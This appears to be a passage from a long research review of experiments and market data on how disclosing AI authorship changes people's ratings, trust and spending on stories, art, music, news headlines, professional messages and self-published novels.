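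Raj and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty. They guessed that readers might mind AI less if the writing seemed less human, so they compared poems with prose, first-person with third-person narrators, and cheerful with sad pieces. None of this made a reliable difference. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in a repeat with new stories. Asking people to judge quality and coherence rather than artistry didn't help either. Reading an article about the emotional abilities of AI improved participants' opinion of those abilities but didn't change the penalty. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment and had no effect in two repeats.

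Testing this many variations will produce some results by chance, and the repeats were a good way to catch them. Raj and colleagues had reason to be careful after their 2023 preprint, *Art-ificial Intelligence*. It found a penalty for emotional first-person poems but no meaningful penalty for short stories, which suggested that the subject and the narrator mattered a lot. They withdrew the preprint in June 2024, and their larger set of experiments found a penalty for stories too.

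In the last three experiments, readers marked a story down about as much when they were told that a person had written it using AI as when they were told that AI had written it. In the final experiment, Raj and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's texts with five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition, presumably written without any AI. Labeling these stories as AI-written lowered their appeal by 0.393 points, and labeling them as written by a person using AI lowered it by 0.390. A false AI label can therefore hurt a human writer's story as much as an accurate one hurts a chatbot's. The result also gives writers who use AI a motive not to disclose it.

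In eight of the experiments, participants also rated how authentic the writing seemed. The AI label lowered overall ratings by 0.327 points in these experiments. When Raj and colleagues allowed for differences in perceived authenticity, only 0.034 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. They conclude that readers like AI writing less because it seems less authentic to them. This is plausible, but the analysis is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants rated authenticity after they had seen the label, and to many of them "authentic" may mean little more than "written by a person". If so, their authenticity ratings mostly repeat what the label told them and don't explain why it lowered their overall ratings. In some experiments, perceived effort or the author's supposed understanding of feelings accounted for the lower ratings equally well. A stronger test would change how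 authentic a story seems without changing the stated author.

### Pictures, and what happens side by side

De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the results of earlier label experiments on pictures in a meta-analysis and grouped the effects by the part of the viewer's experience they concerned. The AI label had a small negative effect on basic perception, such as how colourful a picture looks, though only six studies had measured this. It also had a small effect on emotion and liking, across 27 studies, and a moderate effect on meaning. Meaning here includes judgements of an artist's intent, skill and profundity, according to Dolan (2026) in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*.

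The bias varied widely between studies. It was stronger among older participants, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. In some settings it nearly vanished. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments describe AI as an autonomous artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a material. He said this framing may provoke fears of replacement that don't arise in real galleries. The studies he pooled came out between January 2017 and September 2024, so many predate the best-known image generators.

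In the first of six experiments in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), 119 people each rated 28 images, half with an AI label and half with a human one, assigned at random. The AI label lowered ratings on all eight qualities, including brightness and skill. Ratings of how expensive the image seemed fell the most, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, while liking fell by only 0.12. More than 70% of the participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds of image apart without the labels.

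In the second experiment, each of the 415 participants saw only one kind of label or none. Viewers still rated AI-labelled images as less expensive and less skilful than unlabelled ones, but most of the other differences disappeared. An AI label seems to make people rate a picture as duller mainly when they can compare it with a human-labelled one.

People also rate a painting labelled human-made as more creative after seeing one labelled AI-made. Horton and colleagues showed 789 people two paintings in a row. With a human label, the second painting scored 4.62 for creativity when the first was also labelled human-made and 4.85 when the first was labelled AI-made. A further experiment, with a larger set of images and 709 people chosen to represent the US population, found a similar rise, from 4.95 to 5.14. The effect on estimated value is less certain. Estimates rose only from $148 to $153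 in the first experiment. They rose from $133 to $168 in the second, but chance could explain that difference.

Horton and colleagues also tested a painting that they credited to an artist working with an AI program. Viewers valued it less than a human-labelled painting and more than an AI-labelled one, so they gave the human contribution some credit, unlike in the writing experiments. They attributed 54% of the work to the artist if they had first seen an AI-labelled painting, and 37% if they had first seen a human-labelled one.

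### Ratings compared with money

People give up nothing when they rate a work, so researchers have begun to study what they will give up for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, knew of no earlier experiment that measured actual willingness to spend time or money on AI-generated creative work. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, who read a short biography of Brown and were told that the story was representative of his writing. Half were also told that ChatGPT had written it. The other half had every reason to think Brown wrote it, so the experiment itself presented AI work as human-made.

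The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus, and how many minutes of typing, they would give up to read the ending. Anyone who offered at least as much as a randomly drawn amount gave up that amount, rather than their full offer, and read the ending. Under this rule people do best by stating their true limit, because a lower offer could make them miss an ending they wanted and a higher one could make them give up more than it was worth to them.

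The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, similar to the penalty Raj and colleagues found. But average offers differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups, typing time by 1.7%, and reading time by about 2%. Abel and Johnson suggest that people's stated bias may not carry over into their behavior.

Ratings may also affect spending only slightly, and the experiment may have been too small to detect this. In Abel and Johnson's data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations should then lower the average offer of roughly 18 cents by about 1.3 cents. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations of the offers, and 1.3 cents is probably smaller than that because offers could range from 0 to 50 cents. So the result rules out a large drop in offers but is consistent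 with people paying about 7% less.

Raj and colleagues also ran a small test of whether participants would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. The label made no significant difference. We can conclude little from this, because the label alone hadn't significantly lowered ratings in that experiment either.

The results for music are less favourable to sellers of AI work. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024 with German-speaking listeners. In the first, with 425 participants, disclosing AI made no difference to ratings of electronic dance songs or playlists. The second, which had 1,248 participants according to their working paper, *When Music is Made by AI*, used both pop and dance songs. It varied whether AI or a human had actually made each song and whether listeners were told. Without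 disclosure, listeners wanted to hear the AI songs again more than the human ones. Disclosure reduced both their interest in hearing the AI songs again and the amount they were willing to pay, mainly among pop listeners. Perhaps pop fans care more about the singer, while dance music has used machines openly for decades.

Hypothetical prices can exaggerate the effects of an AI label. In the last experiment by Horton and colleagues, the label cut people's estimates of a painting's value by 62%, but nobody had to buy it. Participants estimating what a painting would sell for also have to guess other people's tastes, and they may expect the art market to be more biased against AI art than they are themselves.

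### Prejudice, inference or the expected answer

The penalty for an AI label might come from prejudice against machines, or from a sensible inference that less skill and thought went into the work. Participants may also just be giving the answer they think the researcher wants.

Participants' desire to please the researcher probably enlarges the effect, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Viewers in Horton's experiments rated AI-labeled work lower on more qualities when they could see both labels, and Abel and Johnson found no measurable effect when participants' answers had a cost. However, most participants in the writing experiments saw only one text with one label, so they had no comparison to help them guess what the researchers were testing. Those who had just read an article praising AI's abilities might well have concluded that the researchers wanted favorable ratings,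 yet they still rated the AI-labeled text lower.

Labels also seem to change what people experience, which is harder to fake than a rating. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes's finding that people imagined fewer stories while listening if they thought AI had composed the music, even when a person had. Readers in Abel and Johnson's AI group were 8.5 percentage points more likely to predict that the professor would use AI for his own novel, and 6.6 points less likely to remember who had said a particular line.

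The ratings that fall help show whether a label's effect comes from prejudice or inference. A picture's colours are the same whoever made it, so rating them lower because of a label is what Koestler called snobbery. But on Dutton's view, skill belongs to the maker, so learning that the maker was different is a good reason to judge it again. The meta-analysis found the largest effect on skill, intent and meaning, where inference is reasonable, and a small one on perception, where it isn't. Horton's second experiment fits this pattern, since the label still affected judgements of skill and price when no comparison was available.

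People also assume less work went into art labelled as AI-made. Horton's participants thought the same painting had taken about 18 hours with an AI label and 36 with a human one. *Humans versus AI* cites an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which the bias against AI art shrank after viewers watched videos of robots making it. According to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, research by Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that labels disclosing AI use on TikTok reduced engagement because viewers thought the creators had made less effort. Signalling more effort reduced the drop in engagement.

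If people were mainly reacting to missing intention, though, a human collaborator should restore some of a work's value. A collaborator did so for the paintings Horton tested but not for the stories in Raj's experiments, perhaps because the collaborators were described differently. Horton's viewers read about a named artist working with an AI program, while Raj's readers were told that a study participant had used AI, which sounds rather like cutting corners on a paid task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

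There is some evidence of prejudice as well. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, found that listeners' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of how much they liked AI-generated music. Horton, however, found the penalty regardless of people's general feelings about AI. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, the neuroscientist Ionela Bara describes a test of quick associations that found no strong automatic preference for human art over AI art. In another of her experiments, viewers who read an explanation of how image generators learn from existing art found it less morally acceptable to make money or win acclaim from the pictures, but liked the pictures just as much. People can evidently object to a process without misjudging the product when asked about the two separately, whereas an overall rating mixes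 them.

Some of the apparent penalty for AI work may be a bonus for human work. Most of these experiments compare an AI label with a human one, so they can't show which label changed the ratings. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of persuasive writing, found that people favoured work they knew to be by humans but did not rate AI work lower. Unlabelled works are an imperfect neutral baseline because most people assume a person made them.

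The penalty seems to come mostly from inferences about skill, effort and intention, and partly from dislike of AI and a wish to give the expected answer. Those inferences can be sensible and still wrong, as they were when readers marked down the prize-winning stories because of a false label.

### What a 6% fall means for a buyer

A story that would score 5.0 with a human label scores about 4.7 with an AI label. Differences in readers' tastes affect ratings far more than that. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. A buyer who clearly preferred one book would usually still choose it. The label would matter more in a choice between two romances with similar covers, plots and prices, as in much of the market Coral Hart sells into.

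The average may also hide a minority with strong views. If one reader in ten gave the story 2 instead of 5 and the other nine still gave it 5, the average would fall to 4.7 as well. Sellers would then lose a tenth of their customers and keep the rest at full price. Abel and Johnson's results lean towards this pattern. About 37% of their participants said they would pay more for human writing, and the AI label lowered this group's ratings by half a standard deviation. The label made almost no difference among those who said they valued human and AI writing equally. Even the 37% offered no less money for the ending of the AI-labelled story. Participants stated their preference after rating the story, so some may have been justifying a low rating.

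In the earlier example of a market where half the novels are AI-made and buyers can't tell which, human writers stay as long as readers discount AI-made novels by no more than 20%, to a value of 8. If readers discounted them by 6.2%, in line with the ratings, the average novel would be worth 9.69, above the 9 that writers need. The discounts in hypothetical valuations of paintings were larger, at 25% in one of Horton's experiments and 62% in another, and would make the market collapse. The evidence from real money is closer to the ratings, but it comes from the end of one short story and a stake of 50 cents.

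All these experiments probably understate the effect of a label printed on a book's cover, because participants had agreed to read whatever they were given. A shopper sees the label before reading anything and can move on to the next book. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their results may not extend to the decision to start a story.

### Works that carry no label

Hart's readers see no AI label, so they are in the same position as Abel and Johnson's participants who believed that Jason Brown had written GPT-4's story. A label experiment estimates how much lower their ratings would be if they knew about the AI, which is roughly what a seller gains by not disclosing it.

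The experiments don't show how readers react when they discover that they were deceived. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an image without knowing its maker, then lowered their rating when they learned that it was AI-made. But nobody had deceived them by selling the picture under a false name or sending them newsletters about a fictitious husband. Readers who feel cheated could be much angrier than the small drop in ratings after an honest label suggests.

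Most label experiments also hold the real maker constant. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* used identical texts under each label, and Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the research doesn't address the quality of AI work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier experiments, which can estimate the effect of a label but not of the actual source. Experiments that do vary the maker suggest that the label and the source can have opposite effects. Listeners preferred the AI songs until they learned that AI had made them, much as readers had rated ChatGPT's imitation poems higher when no author was named. A better model might therefore offset the disclosure penalty, so that people like a labelled AI song as much as an unlabelled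 human one.

In Horton's second experiment, viewers who were told that some of the images were AI-made, but not which ones, rated the whole set as less skilful than did viewers who had heard nothing about AI. The drop was nearly as clear as when every image had an AI label. General suspicion therefore lowered the ratings of human artists' work too, as Noti-Victor fears will happen to novelists. However, the data are from 2018, when few people had reason to wonder whether an image was AI-made, and the viewers who were told about AI were just as willing to call the images art.

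Labelling only some AI works may increase trust in the unlabelled ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research in which putting credibility warnings on some items made the others more believable, even after researchers explained how they had assigned the warnings. If AI labels work the same way and only honest sellers in a shop disclose, buyers would be more likely than they are now to think the undisclosed AI novels were written by people.

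## Experiments on disclosing AI use in professional work

People rely on teachers, advisers, journalists and managers partly because their judgement is hard to check. A student can't easily re-mark her own exam, and most clients couldn't do the work they pay an accountant for. Researchers who study AI use in these jobs therefore measure trust more than enjoyment. For example, they might ask participants whether they would give someone an important task without being able to monitor it.

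### Trust in people who admit using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, business professors at the University of Arizona, published the largest set of experiments in 2025 as "The transparency dilemma". Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that disclosing AI use lowered trust in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

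In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, Schilke and Reimann list the other tasks, including routine emails, application letters and estimates of tax refunds. Legal analysts and hiring managers penalised AI use, as members of the general public did. A dislike of delegation alone doesn't explain this, since students trusted a teacher who graded with AI less than one who used a teaching assistant, according to *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann*, a blog post by the academic Glessmer (2025). People also trusted a person who used AI for a task less than an AI that did the same task alone. Fear of machine errors can't explain that, since the person could have caught some of them.

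Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI was "just a tool". It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to the newsletter of the journal that published the paper (OBHDP, 2025).

People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate penalised its use less, but people who often used AI did not penalise it less. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants judged a fictitious author of six kinds of writing. Those who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, and some even appreciated it. The two results may be compatible despite seeming to conflict, because a person can use a chatbot every day without knowing much about it.

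The 261 readers also thought the author less caring, competent and likeable once they learned that the author had used AI, especially when the writing was emotional or personal. This makes sense if readers use such messages to judge the sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. For example, staff learn less about their manager from a warm thank-you note if a chatbot may have helped write it.

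People can penalize a writer for using AI without thinking less of the work. *LLM or Human?* cites a study by Rae in which people trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought the writer who had used AI was less qualified and less hard-working. The penalty can also mislead people who need good advice. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues that Glessmer describes, people rated AI-generated medical answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, yet trusted answers more if they believed a doctor had written them. Saying that a doctor had used AI did not significantly improve trust.

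Nearly all this evidence comes from a few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the studies it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples. Follow-up studies of news found penalties similar to those Schilke and Reimann found, but one on advertising found both positive and negative effects.

### Legitimacy as the explanation

Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust because it makes the work seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for the setting. Students expect a professor to read their essays, for example, and disclosing AI use draws attention to the fact that the professor didn't. Breaking a norm can lower trust much more than following one raises it.

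In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns. They complained that the practice was unusual, that the acquaintance wasn't doing her job properly, and that it was insincere. Schilke and Reimann call the corresponding qualities typicality, commitment and authenticity. They disclosed that they had ChatGPT score the written answers and then reviewed its scores. The complaints reveal less than they seem to, because the questions led people towards them. For example, one question defined moral legitimacy as doing what is right and sincere, so it is unsurprising that many replies mentioned sincerity.

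In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice from the managing director dismissing a co-worker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading wheel. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the ChatGPT group, 15% below the 2.81 in the other group. Cohen's d was 0.46, about twice the 0.24 for labelled fiction and poems, but with so few participants the true value could be from about 0.05 to 0.9. A dismissal is also a message that people particularly want a human to write.

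The results fit a chain in which the AI use seems unusual, so the director seems less committed and less authentic, and trust falls. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they didn't establish this order, because they measured the three qualities without varying them separately. Participants may also have formed one low opinion of the director and expressed it in every answer.

If this causal chain is right, the penalty for disclosing AI use should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because disclosure would no longer prompt closer scrutiny. Schilke and Reimann expect this, but their earlier finding about frequent users counts somewhat against it, because people who use AI at work apparently still think it improper for others to do so.

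### Distrust when some profiles are AI-written

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, found that people didn't penalise AI when they believed it had written every profile they saw. They showed 389 people ten profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans, and asked how trustworthy each host seemed on a 100-point scale. One group believed that the hosts had written the profiles. The other watched a short video of an AI system that supposedly wrote profiles for every host on the site. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64.

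In the next experiment, participants learned that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans who live among real ones in the film *Blade Runner*.

A correlation like this could arise because people call a profile AI-written when they already distrust the host. A third experiment avoided this problem by using 30 new profiles that other volunteers had already sorted into AI-looking and human-looking. Participants who believed that hosts had written every profile trusted the hosts with AI-looking profiles slightly more, by 1.8 points. When Jakesch and colleagues told participants that some profiles were written by AI and others by hosts, and labelled the AI-looking ones as AI-generated, those hosts scored 2.5 points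 lower than the others. This 4.4-point swing is about 6% of the average rating, much less than the losses in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. The swing was 3.1 points without labels and largest, at 5.0 points, when participants had to guess who wrote each profile before rating the host.

Participants said the AI profiles lacked emotion, but seldom complained that they were inaccurate. Some resented the host, and one wondered "what else they'll be lazy about". This resentment may explain why the effect disappeared when AI wrote everything. If a site uses AI to write every profile, readers can't infer anything about a particular host from its use, but if some hosts write their own, the others seem lazy.

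Later work supports part of this result. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that researchers have found the Replicant Effect in chats, online dating and email, but it uses the name for any loss of trust caused by suspected AI use. The more specific claim about mixing has less support. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) cites a study by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both. A 2026 study of AI-altered video found that trust fell most when people saw it next to unaltered video. Similarly, viewers marked the pictures down more heavily when they saw them beside human-labelled ones.

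Li and Yang, however, found in 2024 that labelling content as AI-generated had no significant effect on its credibility, and *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) also found no effect. The strict version of the Replicant Effect, in which distrust arises only when people see a mix of AI-written and human-written texts, doesn't hold in general. The warehouse participants read only one notice and still trusted the director less. Perhaps they made the comparison themselves, since they knew that some managers write their own letters and others don't. On the evidence so far, mixing strengthens the penalty but isn't necessary for it.

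### What readers think an AI label on news means

The penalty for AI use is much smaller for headlines, where readers decide whether to believe a claim rather than whether to trust a named person. In 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed 1,976 Americans 16 news stories, half true and half false. Each story had one headline written by a human and one by ChatGPT (version 3.5), and each participant saw one of the two. Without labels, people thought ChatGPT's headlines were slightly more accurate.

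The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered readers' ratings of headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 points for a "false" label. The AI label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and for headlines written by humans and by ChatGPT, so it made readers more cautious without helping them tell which stories to believe.

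Altay and Gilardi also tested whether labelling some AI work makes unlabelled work more believable. They labelled only half of the AI headlines for one group, and found no significant change in how people rated headlines without labels. Exposure to AI labels didn't lower general trust in news or journalists either. These results come from headlines read in one sitting, so they don't show what would happen in a bookshop over several years.

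In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi studied why people gave lower ratings to headlines labelled "AI-generated". They recruited 3,003 people in the United States and Britain and gave some of them one of three definitions of the label. In the weakest, a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. In the next, AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strongest, AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

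The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by about 0.1 points on a six-point scale, both for people given no definition of it and for those given the strongest definition. It had no significant effect on people given either of the weaker definitions. Readers who see the label without a definition therefore seem to assume that no person was involved. A newspaper that uses AI only to tidy its prose, but labels the result "AI-generated" without explanation, gets lower ratings because readers assume AI did all the work.

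That result conflicts with Schilke and Reimann, whose participants lost trust even in people who said they had used AI only for proofreading. The difference may be that some participants were judging the work and others the person who made it. A reader can think a tidied headline is as accurate as before, while a client wonders why a designer needed help. Rae's readers fit this explanation, since they rated the writer lower but not the text. Also, with a penalty of only 0.1 points, any small loss that remained after a reassuring definition would be hard to detect.

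*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of the AI use. Only the detailed account reduced trust and subscriptions, but both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often. The study had 40 participants, so the result is tentative. If it holds, a short disclosure would suit both publishers and readers, because it would encourage readers to check sources without reducing their trust.

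### Impressions from AI help that nobody mentions

Professionals who don't disclose AI use may not lose trust if nobody notices it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3 rewrite six real posts from before 2020. They showed the posts without labels to 214 people who used LinkedIn at least monthly. On average, rewriting had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent a post seemed. When asked afterwards which posts AI had altered, participants were right 49% of the time, and they tended to assume a human author when unsure.

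One of the four prompts told the model to add an idea that the original post didn't contain, and readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy and more transparent. The model made up these ideas, and no author checked them. Readers evidently took fuller posts to be more open. All the posts were based on six originals, so the comparison between prompts should be repeated with more original posts.

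AI help can also change what readers believe about the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about their views on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from each writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. Writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their view better.

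About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, readers rated the writers of the AI versions 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. Readers also thought these writers were better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. The same people had written the comparison paragraphs, so these impressions didn't reflect real differences between writers.

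AI made the least confident-sounding writers seem 18.3 points more confident, and the most confident-sounding only 2.6 points more. The paragraphs were political opinions, but the same effect could matter more in a job application or a consultant's report. An employer who reads confidence as a sign of competence would find it harder to tell candidates apart. And if a chatbot turns a surveyor's hesitant notes into firm prose, the buyer may not realise that the surveyor was unsure.

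Writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to make them seem that way didn't change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work either. Röttger and colleagues trained a system that reduced the distortion, but writers liked its paragraphs less.

In a final set of tests, 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found their writing more persuasive, when the AI had distorted more. This seems to clash with the LinkedIn result, but Joos and colleagues always gave the models a finished post. Röttger and colleagues found that distortions were about half as large when the model started from a full paragraph as when it had only a rating. Undisclosed AI help may therefore increase trust mostly in people who let the model do most of the writing.

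### Disclosing or staying silent

People who have used AI at work can admit it and lose some trust now, or say nothing and risk losing more. Schilke told Ober that being exposed by someone else, for instance with an AI detector, was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Ober gives no figure for that loss, so it appears as L in the table below. In the table, trust is 100 if nobody knows about the AI, and the loss from disclosure is 18, the middle of the three measured falls.

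| Choice | Nobody exposes the AI use | Somebody exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 82 | 82 |
| Stay silent | 100 | 100 − L, which is less than 82 |

If the chance of exposure is p, staying silent gives an average of 100 − pL, which is better than 82 as long as p is below 18/L. The next table gives the break-even chance for several values of L.

| Trust lost on exposure (L) | Silence stops paying when the chance of exposure passes |
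|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 27 | 67% |
| 36 | 50% |
| 54 | 33% |
| 100 | 18% |

The last row assumes that exposure destroys all trust, the largest possible loss. Even then, hiding AI use preserves more trust on average than disclosing it if the chance of exposure is below 18%. This threshold is between 16% and 20% when calculated from the separate results for professors and designers. The risk of a lawsuit, a refund or a lost job would lower the threshold. The table also leaves out moral reasons to disclose, such as the belief that hiding AI use is wrong.

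Schilke and Reimann are more reassuring in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), where they write that being upfront may be the better policy because trust falls most when AI use is exposed. That follows only if exposure is likely enough. Readers alone seldom pose much of a risk, as the 49% accuracy on LinkedIn posts suggests. In Dibia's sample of Amazon bestsellers, 4.4% of critical reviews alleged AI authorship, and the book with the most such allegations still had 4.1 stars. That percentage doesn't measure a given author's chance of being caught, and some of the allegations may be false. A colleague who sees the prompts, or an employer with good detection software, is a greater risk.

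The risk of being found out also grows with each report. If each report a consultant sends has a 2% chance of revealing the AI use, the chance that at least one has done so is 18% after ten reports and 51% after 35. If disclosure lowers trust by the same 18 points however often the consultant repeats it, silence can be the better choice for a single report and still be a bad policy for a career. The experiments don't show whether trust would fall as much with a long-standing client, because Schilke and Reimann mostly studied first impressions of strangers.

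An employer who wants honesty can raise the chance of exposure by enforcing a disclosure rule. Schilke and Reimann warn that without enforcement, only those who obey the rule are penalized. Alternatively, the employer can try to reduce the penalty for disclosure. If AI use became so ordinary that the penalty for admitting it fell to 3 points, while the penalty for being exposed stayed at 36, workers would do better to disclose once the chance of exposure passed about 8%. But the penalty for exposure would stay that high only if people were punishing the concealment itself, and they are probably punishing some of the AI use too.

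## Sales, streaming and review data from real markets

Most buyers of AI-made work never see a label. Unlike label experiments, sales and streaming data can't isolate the effect of what people believe about who made a work. But they show what people spend their own money and time on, and how other writers and musicians fare when large amounts of AI-made work enter the market.

### Fourteen thousand self-published novels

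*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed sales data and is the source of the figure Kalau reported, a fifth of the self-published catalogue. It covers 14,419 genre fiction e-books published between January 2023 and March 2026, about 60% of them romances. None had a label telling buyers whether it contained AI text.

One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily Amazon sales through June 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, so listings with almost no sales are missing. They then drew a random sample from the rest and got the full text of each book by asking the author, borrowing it from a library or buying it.

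Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every chapter through Pangram 3.3, an automated detector that splits a text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. The researchers call a score above 25% "substantial" AI text. The table compares the three groups by sales from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
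|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none. Such books made up only 10% of the best-selling 5% of the sample. But these figures cover three years, during which these books' share of the sample's sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then, they made up 31% of the newcomers to the top 25 in each genre.

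A few AI-heavy books did very well. The most successful earned $643,000 in its first year from 80,431 sales, before Amazon's commission, and each of the top 15 earned at least $220,000. The byline with the highest revenue from AI-heavy books made $1.7 million from eight titles, so some successful bylines publish more slowly than Coral Hart.

### The 25% line and the detector

The 25% cut-off is arbitrary, so Chakrabarty and colleagues repeated the calculation with others. At a 10% cut-off, the AI-heavy group has 24.9% of the books and 16.1% of the sales. At 50%, it has 15.0% of the books and 7.9% of the sales. The group's share of sales is smaller than its share of books at every cut-off, and the proportional gap grows as the cut-off rises.

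No cut-off in Pangram's AI-detection score separates AI-generated books from AI-assisted ones in the sense that matters to readers. A novelist who has a chatbot polish her own paragraphs may get a high score if the polishing is heavy enough for Pangram to detect, but taking a plot from a chatbot doesn't raise the score.

The results also depend on the detector's accuracy. In tests on more than 566,000 texts, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI ones. If each of 100 passages in an entirely human novel had an independent 0.04% chance of being flagged, about 4% of such novels would have at least one flagged passage and land in the middle group. Such errors would almost never push a human novel over 25%, unless the author's style repeatedly triggered the detector.

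AI text that detectors miss is a bigger worry. Dibia cites an experiment in which leading detectors flagged 97% of literary prose that came straight from a prompt, but only 3% of prose from a model with extra training on one author's books. A seller who used such a model would probably count as a human writer in this study. If that seller's books sell well, the study understates AI's market share and makes human authors look more successful than they are.

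### Whether AI books reduce what other books earn

Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that AI books dilute the market, meaning that the number of books grows faster than readers' spending, which reduces what each book earns. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of sampled books that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by about 54%.

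That fall in average sales is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. It starts with very few titles, all of them new, and older ones accumulate over time. Most books sell best when they are new, so the average would have dropped over these three years even without AI chatbots.

Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem. By this measure, revenue per book rose in 2024 but was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. For books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI books lowering the average can't fully explain the fall. The exception was the combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror group, which AI reached latest and least, and where human books earned 35% more.

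The evidence suggests crowding but is circumstantial, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational. A fashion for fantasy would produce the same exception. They also point out that books without AI text held 88% of top-25 places where AI books were rarest and 63% where AI books were most common. Part of that difference is expected, because a group with more books in the catalogue will win more places if its books sell at all.

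Their account also fits the finding that human-written books' sales lead over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so each new book competes directly for the same reading time.

Unlike in the lemons model, book prices needn't change here, because each book sells fewer copies instead. A label would help human writers only if it persuaded enough readers to avoid AI books. If most readers didn't mind, the crowding would continue even if every book were honestly labelled.

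### Ratings across the whole Amazon catalogue

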